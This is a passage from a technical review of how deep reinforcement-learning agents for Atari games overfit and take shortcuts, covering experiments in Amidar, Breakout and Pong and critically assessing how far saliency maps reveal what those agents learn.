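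The collapse with filled segments also rules out the possibility that the agent ignored the screen and just repeated memorised moves. Such an agent would have stayed safe, because the enemies would have been where they always are, and it would have lost little more than the reward for the one to four segments already filled. The real agent lost far more. Littman, one of the co-authors, sums up the agent in his slides *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms* as having learned a path instead of principles. That seems right, if we add that each step of the path depends on a familiar screen.

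This failure is almost the reverse of the one in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent continued on its old route past the new pellet. In Amidar, continuing would have been a good choice, but the agent couldn't do it.

### Why the value estimates were too high

In the unmodified game, the network's errors were small and spread about evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated the value, with larger errors in the unreachable ones. The overestimates are easy to explain when the agent stands still. Rewards in this setup are never negative, so an agent that waits for an enemy to reach it earns exactly zero, and any positive prediction is too high.

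Witty and colleagues found that conditions with low reward had high value error, and inferred that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge a state's value. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because if the estimate stays the same while the reward falls, the error must rise. Their chart also divides each error by the reward in the same condition, which makes the errors look largest where the reward is small. The result does show that the network's value estimates didn't fall in step with its rewards, so its output gave no sign that the situation was unfamiliar.

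Overestimation doesn't by itself explain why the agent stood still. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) points out, if all values are too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions is unchanged and the agent plays as well as before. So the network must also have ranked the actions wrongly, giving the highest value to one that left the player in place. After such an action, the next screen is almost identical except for the enemies, so the network is likely to choose the same action again.

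### What made agents generalise better

Witty and colleagues tried three remedies modelled on standard advice for overfitting: more data, a smaller network and more varied data.

More training didn't help the agent generalise. Copies saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions earned more reward in the ordinary game the longer they had trained, but the copies with less training generalised slightly better. The difference was minimal, so this is weak evidence that the agent became more overfitted with training, but it counts against the idea that the agent just needed to train for longer.

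Smaller networks gave mixed results. Halving the dense layers from 512 to 256 units helped more than any other cut, as one would expect if the dense layers do the memorising. Removing the last of the three convolutional layers also helped, mainly when the enemies had changed, but it made the network larger. Without that layer, the dense layers receive a 9×9 map instead of a 7×7 one, or 5,184 features instead of 3,136. A dense layer of 512 units needs about a million extra weights for the added features, while the removed convolutional layer had only about 37,000. The gain may have come from the narrower windows, 20 pixels wide instead of 36, or from the finer map.

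Varying the agents' experience during training helped most. Some agents began every training episode with 30 or 50 random actions. Fifty actions take little more than three seconds of play if each lasted the usual four frames. The agent with 50 did better than the baseline agent in every condition, and it collected almost twice as much reward when starting from positions reached by human players and on all five kinds of changed board. With a shifted enemy, it did nearly as well as the benchmark agent that had trained on shifted enemies.

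*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for effects like this. In its simplest example, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross from one of its four ends, and each starting point has its own background colour. On the best routes, the colour predicts the right move perfectly. An agent that sees only those routes learns to choose moves by colour and fails when the background is new. If it also trains on the other positions, each colour appears with several moves, and the agent is more likely to learn to use its position.

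The pattern of filled segments in Amidar could have the same role as the colour. Once an agent follows one route through a deterministic game, each pattern occurs at only one stage of that route, with the player in one area and the enemies at one point in their movements. The network can use any of these cues to pick the next move. Random opening moves vary which cues appear together, so an agent that has seen the same enemy positions with different segments filled has less to gain from relying on the exact pattern.

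Weltevrede and colleagues also found that how an agent explores affects how well it generalises. Their method, Explore-Go, starts each training episode with an exploration phase of random length, after which the agent plays normally. In a grid world of four connected rooms, it generalised better to unreachable layouts than a method that explores throughout, even though that method visited more of the game. They attribute this to more accurate value estimates. An agent that plays normally from an unusual state learns what that state is worth under its own policy, whereas an agent that explores constantly reaches many states but estimates their values poorly. The random openings in Amidar also put exploration before normal play.

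The improvement is limited. If an agent has lost nine tenths of its reward, doubling the remainder brings it to only a fifth of the original. Littman's assessment is less positive than the paper's, and he writes in his slides that more diverse training "helps a bit".

### Distances in the last layer

Witty and colleagues recorded the activations in the network's last layer on the changed boards and measured how far they lay from the activations for training states. The distances were largest for random player starts and filled segments, the two changes that hurt the agent most. They conclude that the agent doesn't "recognize" these states.

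In Amidar, the network registered the change strongly, so the fault lies in how it responded. It did not confuse states that differ in important ways, which is roughly what Annasamy and Sycara suspected had happened with the pellet in Ms. Pac-Man.

Even a good representation might produce a large distance, because a board with a filled segment really is different. We would need to know whether the distance is out of proportion to what the change means for play. One could check this by comparing it with the distance between two training states that differ by one segment and call for the same move. Without that comparison, the measurement shows that distance and failure occur together, but not that the distance causes the failure.

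It is also weak evidence about the convolutional layers, because the last layer comes after the dense ones. A unit at the end of the encoder covers a 36-by-36-pixel square. If the filled segment is further than that from the player, every unit whose window contains the player gives exactly the same output as at a normal start. The units around the segment give much the same output as they do in an ordinary game after the player has covered it, as long as no enemy is nearby. So each local feature can be familiar even though the combination is new. The dense layers are the first to receive the combination, so in such cases the trouble probably begins there. Witty and colleagues don't break down their results by the segment's distance from the player, which would have helped test this reasoning.

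### Retraining on frozen convolutional layers

Witty and colleagues isolated the encoder in one experiment. They froze the convolutional layers of their trained agents and retrained the dense layers for 25 million steps in a version of the game where enemies choose their path based on the track around them instead of following the timetable.

Only the convolutional features carried over, so the retrained dense layers could not learn to avoid the new enemies unless those features encoded the enemies' positions and the layout of the track around them. This is the only result in the paper that bears directly on whether the convolutional features are shallow, because the others come from the behaviour of the whole network or from its last layer.

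Witty and colleagues expected agents with useful convolutional features to learn the new game well, and research on image recognition had linked transferable features to good generalisation. That link didn't hold in Amidar, where the agents with random openings were clearly better on changed boards but their reward after retraining didn't follow the same pattern. The paper gives no scores for this experiment, so we don't know how well the retrained agents played.

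One plausible reason is that the benefit of random openings was in the dense layers. If varied experience had made these layers better at handling new combinations of familiar features, the benefit would show on changed boards and disappear when the layers were retrained. This would fit both the gain from halving the dense layers and the argument about distant segments.

Another possibility is that none of the encoders represented the enemies well. If enemies follow a timetable, an agent can avoid them by timing its own moves to match, and random opening moves don't change the timetable. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) tested a related agent for this in *Toybox*, a later set of rebuilt games by members of the same group. The agent had trained with a policy-gradient method against enemies on fixed loops. When they gave the enemies new rules of movement and removed the player's ability to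 jump over them, the agent died quickly under every new rule, though it still did about as well as before against the old loops. They concluded that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. But they didn't retrain any layers, so the encoder may have located the enemies well while the dense layers made little use of that information.

The two tests also require different things of the agent. The rules stay the same on a changed board, and Witty and colleagues note that the agent may return to states it knows and use its old policy there. New enemies change which moves are best throughout the game, so an agent's reward after retraining depends on how well it learns a somewhat different game. This could vary for reasons that have little to do with unfamiliar boards.

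The result would have been much easier to interpret alongside a network trained from scratch against the new enemies and a network with frozen, untrained filters. If the frozen encoder did as well as the network trained from scratch, its features contained what the game requires. The comparison with untrained filters would show how much the learned features contribute.

In the abstract of the journal version, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2021) still conclude that the results "call into question" how far deep Q-networks learn generalised representations. The agent's standing still is good evidence for doubting the network as a whole, but the transfer result is, if anything, evidence against extending that doubt to the convolutional layers. If poor convolutional features were the main reason agents failed on new boards, the agents that failed less should have had better features to pass on, and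 there was no sign that they did.

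## Breakout's tunnel: testing what saliency maps seem to show

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks at the top. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind the bricks and destroys many of them as it bounces between the wall and the ceiling. Strong agents learn to do this, and saliency maps of their networks often have a bright patch on the tunnel.

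In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested whether such an agent recognises tunnels and aims at them, which would count against the claim that its features are shallow. They moved the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright patch on the saliency map should have moved with the tunnel and changed little, but it didn't.

### Three ways to compute a saliency map

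*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the simplest kind, the Jacobian map, to Atari agents. It takes the gradient of the network's value estimate with respect to each pixel and ignores the sign:

$$|\nabla_s \hat V(s;\theta)|$$

Here $\hat V(s;\theta)$ is a network's estimate of the reward from screen $s$ onwards, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. A pixel is bright if a slight change to it would change the estimate a lot. One backward pass gives the whole map, but the map shows only the effects of tiny changes. Dimming a ball slightly might have no effect even if removing it would have a large one.

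Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found Jacobian maps hard to interpret and blurred one small patch of the screen at a time instead. This is a perturbation map. Each pixel of the altered screen has the brightness

$$p' = m\,b + (1-m)\,p$$

where $p$ is the pixel's original brightness and $b$ is its brightness in a blurred copy of the whole screen. The weight $m$ is largest at the point $(i,j)$ and fades with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. So the patch around $(i,j)$ comes from the blurred copy and the rest from the original.

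Their agents were actor-critic agents, which have two outputs. The actor gives the action probabilities, and the critic estimates future reward, which helps in training but doesn't choose moves. The actor's saliency at $(i,j)$ is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of screens so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last screen blurred at $(i,j)$. The critic's saliency is half the squared change in its estimate. Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80×80 image, which takes 256 altered screens per map.

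Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures and paints over it in the background colour, which gives a new screen $s_o$. The object's saliency is

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive $w$ means the network predicts more reward from action $a$ when the object is present, and a negative $w$ means it predicts less. These maps are easier to read than the others, but people still find them difficult. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether a set of object maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

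### What early researchers saw

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, combined Jacobian maps with a picture of how a DQN groups its states. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 states of a game and used t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions. In Breakout, one group of clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. The agent stayed in these clusters until it had finished the tunnel, then moved to clusters where the ball was above or below the wall. They conclude that the network organises the game into a hierarchy of stages.

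One cluster came from a bug in the emulator that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high value as states with a finished tunnel, although the two kinds of state look different. Zahavy and colleagues infer that the representation reflects the game's dynamics and not only its pixels.

That is some evidence against purely superficial features, but a network that had memorised its training states could produce the same clusters. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the Q-values, so training tends to give similar activations to states with similar expected returns, whether the network has learned a general rule or memorised each state. All these states came from the agent's normal play, and the 512 numbers come from a dense layer, so the clusters provide little evidence about the encoder.

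In Pac-Man, the clusters are more consistent with memorisation. States in the same cluster shared a pattern of remaining pellets and a player location, and the agent collected the four bonus pellets in a fixed order at nearly fixed times. Zahavy and colleagues called this a location-based policy two years before Annasamy and Sycara suspected their own agent of memorising positions.

Greydanus and colleagues described the Breakout agent as entering a "tunneling mode". In their example, the critic's map was nearly dark, but 20 frames later the far left of the wall lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, the actor's map and then the critic's highlighted a single alien before the agent shot it. They interpreted this as aiming.

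They also used the maps to look for faults, and found that some of their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents had maps that were bright on the corridors the player had cleared, but not on the player or the ghosts. They suggest that these agents used the cleared corridors as a stand-in for the player's position. If so, the agents had learned a shortcut, because the edge of the cleared area coincides with the player only while she is entering new corridors.

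### Agents that read the answer off the screen

To check their saliency maps against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues built agents that cheated. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to imitate the strong one. Control agents got the same training with random hint pixels. All the agents in both groups played at or above human level after 3 million frames, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play.

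In all three games, the saliency maps clearly distinguished the cheating agents from the control agents. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one cheating agent and one control agent playing Breakout, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 15 students chose the cheating agent and 11 the control. With maps, 8 chose the cheating agent and 18 the control. Each time, five couldn't tell.

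This is good evidence that a perturbation map can reveal a cue that an agent shouldn't be using, and that people without training can understand the map. However, the test was well suited to the maps, because the hint pixels sat in a part of the screen with no game objects, so their location alone revealed the cheating. In an earlier workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues called the example "contrived". A bright patch on Breakout's tunnel is harder to interpret, because an agent that understands tunnels and one that has memorised a corner of the wall would both depend on the same pixels.

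### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps for game-playing agents. Eleven of them used the maps to support a total of 46 claims about what an agent does. All of these claims treated the bright areas as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further evidence.

Two of the three are Annasamy and Sycara's tests with the extra pellet and the upside-down aliens, but the hypotheses behind those tests came from decoded keys, not saliency maps. The third concerns Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. Researchers thought their agent hadn't learned to surface, ran more games, and found that it mostly died of suffocation. So the record for claims based on saliency maps themselves is even worse than three in 46.

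Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. Zahavy and colleagues write of a diver in Seaquest that the network "misunderstood as an enemy", and another paper has an agent that "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal. Atrey and colleagues recommend putting such claims into a fixed form:

> {concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

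For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. Written this way, the claim implies what should happen if someone moves the tunnel.

They also sort the changes an experimenter can make into three kinds:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
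| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causation. It describes an experimenter who tries to change one thing but accidentally changes others too, like someone with thick fingers pressing two keys at once.

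Most saliency maps rely on distorted screens. A blurred ball never occurs in the game, so the network's response to it may not reflect how it responds to any real state. Semantics-preserving changes avoid this problem because the game itself draws the new screen. The table has no separate row for changing only the concept under test, such as by putting a pellet beside the player, though this is often the most useful experiment for finding out whether an agent represents a relation.

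### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues used A2C, an actor-critic method, to train an agent with the standard network on Breakout. They ran it in Toybox, so they could set the game state directly.

They started from a frame where the saliency map had a bright patch on the tunnel. When they mirrored the wall from left to right, the saliency pattern changed instead of mirroring, and the same happened when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. When they slid the wall sideways, the tunnel became dimmer as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still wasn't symmetric. They conclude that the brightness had depended heavily on the tunnel's location, not just its presence.

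This fits the suspicion that the agent relied on fixed positions. That reliance more likely comes from the dense layers than the convolutional ones, because sliding the wall mostly moves the same convolutional features to other cells. Mirroring is a less clean test, because a filter that responds to the left edge of a gap may not respond to the right edge.

The experiment doesn't test the last part of the claim, because Atrey and colleagues measured where the map was bright, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at a shifted tunnel even if its map was dimmer there. The paper also shows the effect on example frames and gives no averages for Breakout. The result undermines the argument that a bright tunnel on the map means the agent has a general concept of tunnels, but it doesn't show how well the agent plays when the tunnel is moved.

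Greydanus and colleagues' example also leaves open whether the agent was aiming for a tunnel. The tunnel was bright in the critic's map, while the actor's map for the trained Breakout agent was bright on the ball and paddle. The critic estimates future reward but doesn't choose moves, so its map is evidence that the agent expected more reward once a tunnel was under way. The agent could learn to expect that without ever trying to make a tunnel.

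### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player in the saliency maps. The score has no effect on which move is best, so this looks like a shortcut. The enemies follow a timetable and the agent usually takes the same route, so the score shows how far along the route the agent is. The network could use it to look up the next move.

To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the score shown on the screen in four ways and followed the agent for up to 1,000 steps, averaging the results over 50 games. The last column gives the correlation between the loss of reward and the change in the score's brightness on the object saliency map, both relative to the unmodified game.

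| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 |

The reward suffered to different degrees, typically because the agent died early, while the score stayed about as bright as before. The correlations are weak. Even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. (The paper's text calls all but one of them insignificant, but its own table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. With this many data points, a very weak correlation can still be statistically significant.)

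Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, and they're right that nobody could have used the maps to predict which change would do the most harm. But the result also partly supports the maps. They indicated that the network depended on the score, and changing the score did hurt the agent, but they couldn't show how the agent used it. The score is also another cue that might have misled Witty and colleagues' agent when they filled in a line segment.

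In the other Amidar test, the researchers checked whether enemies were brighter on the saliency maps when they were near the player. They had that impression from watching the maps, and one would expect it if the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They measured each of the five enemies' distance from the player over 1,000 frames. With object saliency, four of the correlations between distance and brightness were −0.04, 0.12, −0.28 and 0.05. The paper prints −0.298 for the remaining enemy, but the p-value of 0.35 fits −0.0298. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away by hand, all five correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant.

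In perturbation maps, however, all five enemies were brighter when they were nearer the player during normal play, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32, so the impression had some basis. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation was no longer significant for four of the five, although they had less data for this test. The method may also create part of the correlation, because blurring an enemy very close to the player also blurs the player.

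These results fit Toybox's earlier evidence that an Amidar agent had memorised the enemies' paths more than it had learned to avoid enemies. They don't settle the question, because an agent could compute the distance to an enemy without its saliency map brightening in proportion. A more direct test would check whether the agent turns away when an enemy appears in front of it.

### A map can misreport the network

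A saliency map may be wrong about which pixels matter to the network. Even when it is right, the viewer may draw a conclusion that the map can't support.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, checked whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They tested five methods that make these maps by altering the input image, using DQN agents for four games and 1,000 states from each game. They replaced each network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a lot as the weights are replaced.

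Most methods passed, but Greydanus and colleagues' blur method depended little on the weights of the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which adds up the changes in the scores of all actions. Suppose an agent gives three actions the scores 2, 1 and 0. Blurring one patch raises all three by 1, so the saliency is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, although the action probabilities stay the same. Blurring another patch changes the scores to 1, 2 and 0. The agent now prefers a different action, but the saliency is only ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the output layer.

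They also tested whether the bright pixels were the ones that mattered. They hid the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the brightest on the map. If the map is good, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly. Among other things, they measured the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action looks than the state's average. In Ms. Pac-Man, with the hidden pixels blacked out, a method called SARFA scored 1.70, the blur method 0.15 and a random order 0.06.

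The results were different when the covered pixels were filled with random noise instead of black. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, uncovering pixels in random order gave a better advantage score than any of the saliency methods as first tuned. SARFA and simple occlusion did better when the researchers changed how those methods altered the image, but then they did poorly with black. No method worked well in every setting, so a saliency map shows how sensitive the network is to one particular way of altering the image.

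The tests also separated pixels that affect the choice of action from pixels that affect the value of a state. SARFA, which focuses on the choice of action, never highlighted the displayed score in the maps the researchers inspected, while the other methods regularly did. When a map highlights the score, the network may therefore be using it only to estimate the state's value. In Amidar, only an experiment showed that the score also affected how well the agent played.

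### A faithful map still leaves out how

Even a perfect saliency map would not reveal whether a feature is shallow. Imagine a game on a row of numbered cells, with one player and one pellet. Three agents each compute a score for moving right:

- The lookup agent gives 1 if the player is in cell 12 and the pellet in cell 13, and 0 otherwise.
- The additive agent gives 0.5 if the player is in cell 12, plus 0.5 if there is a pellet anywhere.
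- The relational agent gives 1 if the pellet is in the cell just right of the player, wherever they are, and 0 otherwise.

| Screen | Lookup | Additive | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player in 12, pellet in 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, player removed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same, pellet removed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Player in 30, pellet in 31 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Player in 12, pellet in 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows contain all the data used to make an object saliency map. For each agent, removing the player lowers the score as much as removing the pellet, so both objects are equally bright. The additive agent's drops are smaller, but heat maps normally show brightness relative to the brightest spot, which makes the three maps identical.

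The last two rows distinguish the agents. Moving both objects together tests whether the rule depends on fixed positions, and moving the pellet to the other side tests whether it depends on how the two are arranged. No saliency map of the original screen contains this information, because saliency methods only remove or blur things in place.

Comparing saliency maps across several screens can help, as it did with Breakout's wall. But an experimenter who does this is already changing the game, and might as well record the agent's actions too.

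### How saliency moves during training

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method that doesn't alter the screen. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

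$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution to it from unit $i$ in the layer below. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, it passes relevance of 4 and 2 back to them. Total relevance stays the same at every layer, so one can add up the relevance of all pixels in an object.

In six training runs of a DQN on Breakout, relevance was first concentrated on the ball. Later the paddle gained relevance, and finally the corners, where the agents had learned to dig tunnels. Lapuschkin and colleagues read this as "the unfolding of strategic behavior". It shows that the network came to depend more on the tunnel area as the agents took up the strategy. But since the tunnels were always at the corners, a network that had memorised their position would have shown the same increase in relevance there.

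The researchers did test their reading of an image classifier, which had apparently learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. Cutting out the tag weakened its horse prediction, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari made the classifier label it a horse. They ran no such experiment for Breakout, but they did notice a revealing failure. After losing a ball late in the game with the paddle far off-centre, the agent kept pressing right against the wall and didn't launch a new ball until an occasional random move got it unstuck. They blame a lack of training on boards with few bricks left, and note that a person who understood the rules would have carried on playing.

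Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) made this kind of tracking more systematic in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They calculated each object's share of relevance over a fixed set of 50 screens and followed it through training. They compared four training methods, using ten agents per method and the same architecture for all of them.

In Breakout, relevance first moved from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle in all four methods, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of relevance then rose back to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN (a variant that predicts a range of possible returns), but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO.

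The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at times during training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covers a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. (This doesn't test whether the agents read the number, because only its colour changed.)

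The saliency maps suggested a weakness, and a controlled experiment confirmed it. The result is also fairly direct evidence of a superficial feature, since the bricks kept their positions and their role in the game. All four kinds of agent share one architecture, so the weakness must come from how they were trained. The researchers attribute part of the difference between agents to the replay memory that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. They also note that the maps alone cannot show whether an agent uses a feature, so they combine them with tests of behaviour.

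The experiment doesn't identify which layers are at fault. The A2C and PPO agents may have filters that respond to bricks of any colour, or their dense layers may give the bricks little weight. It would help to freeze a DQN agent's encoder, retrain its dense layers on walls of several colours, and then test the agent on a new colour.

### An Atari console with known answers

All these studies lack ground truth, an independent account of how the system works that they could check an explanation against. We know every weight of a trained network, but not which description of its calculations is right. The hint pixels came close to providing ground truth, because the experimenters had planted the cue themselves.

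In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari 2600 as a program that lets them calculate gradients from the joystick and the game's code to the pixels on the screen. In all 64 games they tested, its memory and picture exactly matched those of an established emulator. Because every step of the machine is known, they have ground truth for checking whether a gradient map of the console itself is correct.

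Their demonstration uses Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the player's cannon. The cannon's position is a whole number, so a tiny change in the joystick input doesn't shift it, and the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is exactly zero. A saliency map based on that gradient would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect, even though the system's workings are fully known. With a smoothed version of the position, the entire gradient falls on the cannon, and the gradient for pushing right has the correct sign.

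Maier and colleagues don't yet study a trained agent or rank saliency methods, and the known mechanism ends at the screen image, which is the input to an agent's network. But connecting a network to the console could let researchers trace its output back through the pixels to the game's memory, for example to the byte that stores the ball's position. They could then study how the agent's choice depends on the positions of two objects, which addresses the question about relations more directly than any heat map of the screen.

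## Pong's opponent and other simplified games

In Pong, the agent plays against a simple program that moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The opponent's paddle is therefore almost always level with the ball, apart from a small delay. An agent can position its own paddle correctly by matching the height of the opponent's paddle, without tracking the ball.

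Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents depend on the opponent in this way. Saliency maps had suggested that the agents played soundly, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. The researchers changed the game and recorded the score, unlike in the experiment with Breakout's tunnel.

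### How a decision tree revealed the shortcut

They noticed the problem in an object-centric agent, which receives a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Software reads this list from the console's memory. Fixed functions then calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a small network uses these numbers to choose an action. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In one Skiing state, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

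In Pong, the tree chose moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To see why this worked, Delfosse and colleagues recorded positions every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent would have earned nearly the same reward by following either one. The researchers suggest that the agent preferred the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, but that is doubtful for an agent that reads positions from the game's memory instead of the image.

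In the next test, the opponent was invisible but kept playing. In the normal game, where matches end at 21 points, the object-centric agent won by 17.2 points on average, and a PPO agent with the standard convolutional network won by 16.4. Against the invisible opponent, both fell to about the level of random play, which loses by 20.7. DQN agents failed in a similar way.

To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the object list and trained a new agent. It won by 17.5 points and could also play against the invisible opponent. The second result was guaranteed because this agent's input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible. The 17.5-point win is more informative because it shows that an agent can play well without seeing the opponent. The original agents didn't need the shortcut, but their training didn't discourage it.

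### Keeping the opponent still

Pong never shows a screen without an opponent, so an agent might fail on one just because it looks unfamiliar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a change that avoids this problem. The opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent and moves again once the agent has returned it, so the opponent plays no better than before.

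| Training method | Normal opponent | Still opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| Munchausen DQN | 20 | −16 |
| Iterated Q-network | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The second, third and fourth methods are variants of DQN. IMPALA trains an actor-critic agent on experience from many copies of the game at once. Only IMPALA's agents still won, while agents trained with the other five methods lost heavily to an opponent they had beaten before.

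In the standard network, this shortcut has to be in the dense layers, because no convolutional feature depends on both paddles and only the dense layers can compare their heights. Once the ball is well into the agent's half, no convolutional feature depends on both the ball and the opponent's paddle either. The local features are then familiar and only their combination is new, as with a distant segment in Amidar.

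The encoder may still be part of the problem. If the agent can rely on the opponent's paddle, training puts little pressure on the encoder to develop filters that locate the small ball precisely. Freezing the encoder and retraining the dense layers against the still opponent would test this.

The shortcut also complicates the claim that agents ignore relations between objects. The decision tree used a relation, the difference in height between the two paddles, but for the wrong pair of objects. The pixel-based agents may compute the same difference. If they do, stopping the opponent near the top of the screen should make the agent's paddle move to the top too. The published scores don't show where the paddles went.

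### Easier games as a test

The still opponent comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the software edits the console's memory during play. In Pong, it checks the byte that holds the ball's horizontal speed, and when the ball is moving towards the agent, it writes the opponent's previous height back into memory.

Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on versions that were at least as hard as the original. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used the modes and difficulty settings that came with the original Atari games. They trained DQN on one setting, tested it on others, and found that it had overfitted to the first. Two standard remedies helped: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a penalty on large weights. The resulting features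 were also a better starting point for further training on the other settings. This suggests that overfitting depends partly on how researchers train the network, and not only on its architecture.

A low score on a harder version of a game is hard to interpret, because an agent that understands the original might still struggle. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose mainly simplifications, which they define as changes that leave people's performance at least as good as before. If an agent fails on these versions and people don't, added difficulty is less likely to be the reason.

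The researchers tested the six training methods on 32 variations of 17 games, although C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and played 30 times under each condition. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, before and after the change. For people, the researchers averaged each participant's scores in the same way and then took the mean across participants.

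| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
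| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

All six methods did considerably worse on the variations overall. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games that people also played. The results also confirm that training with sticky actions, as these agents had, doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

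In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road and can only move it up or down. HackAtari has two versions in which every car stands still, with the cars in different places. Each agent did much better with one arrangement of cars than the other, but not always the same one. PPO scored 8 in the first version and 39 in the second, Munchausen DQN scored 0 and 40, and IMPALA scored 35 and 11. People made about 36 crossings in the first version, so the road was clearly passable.

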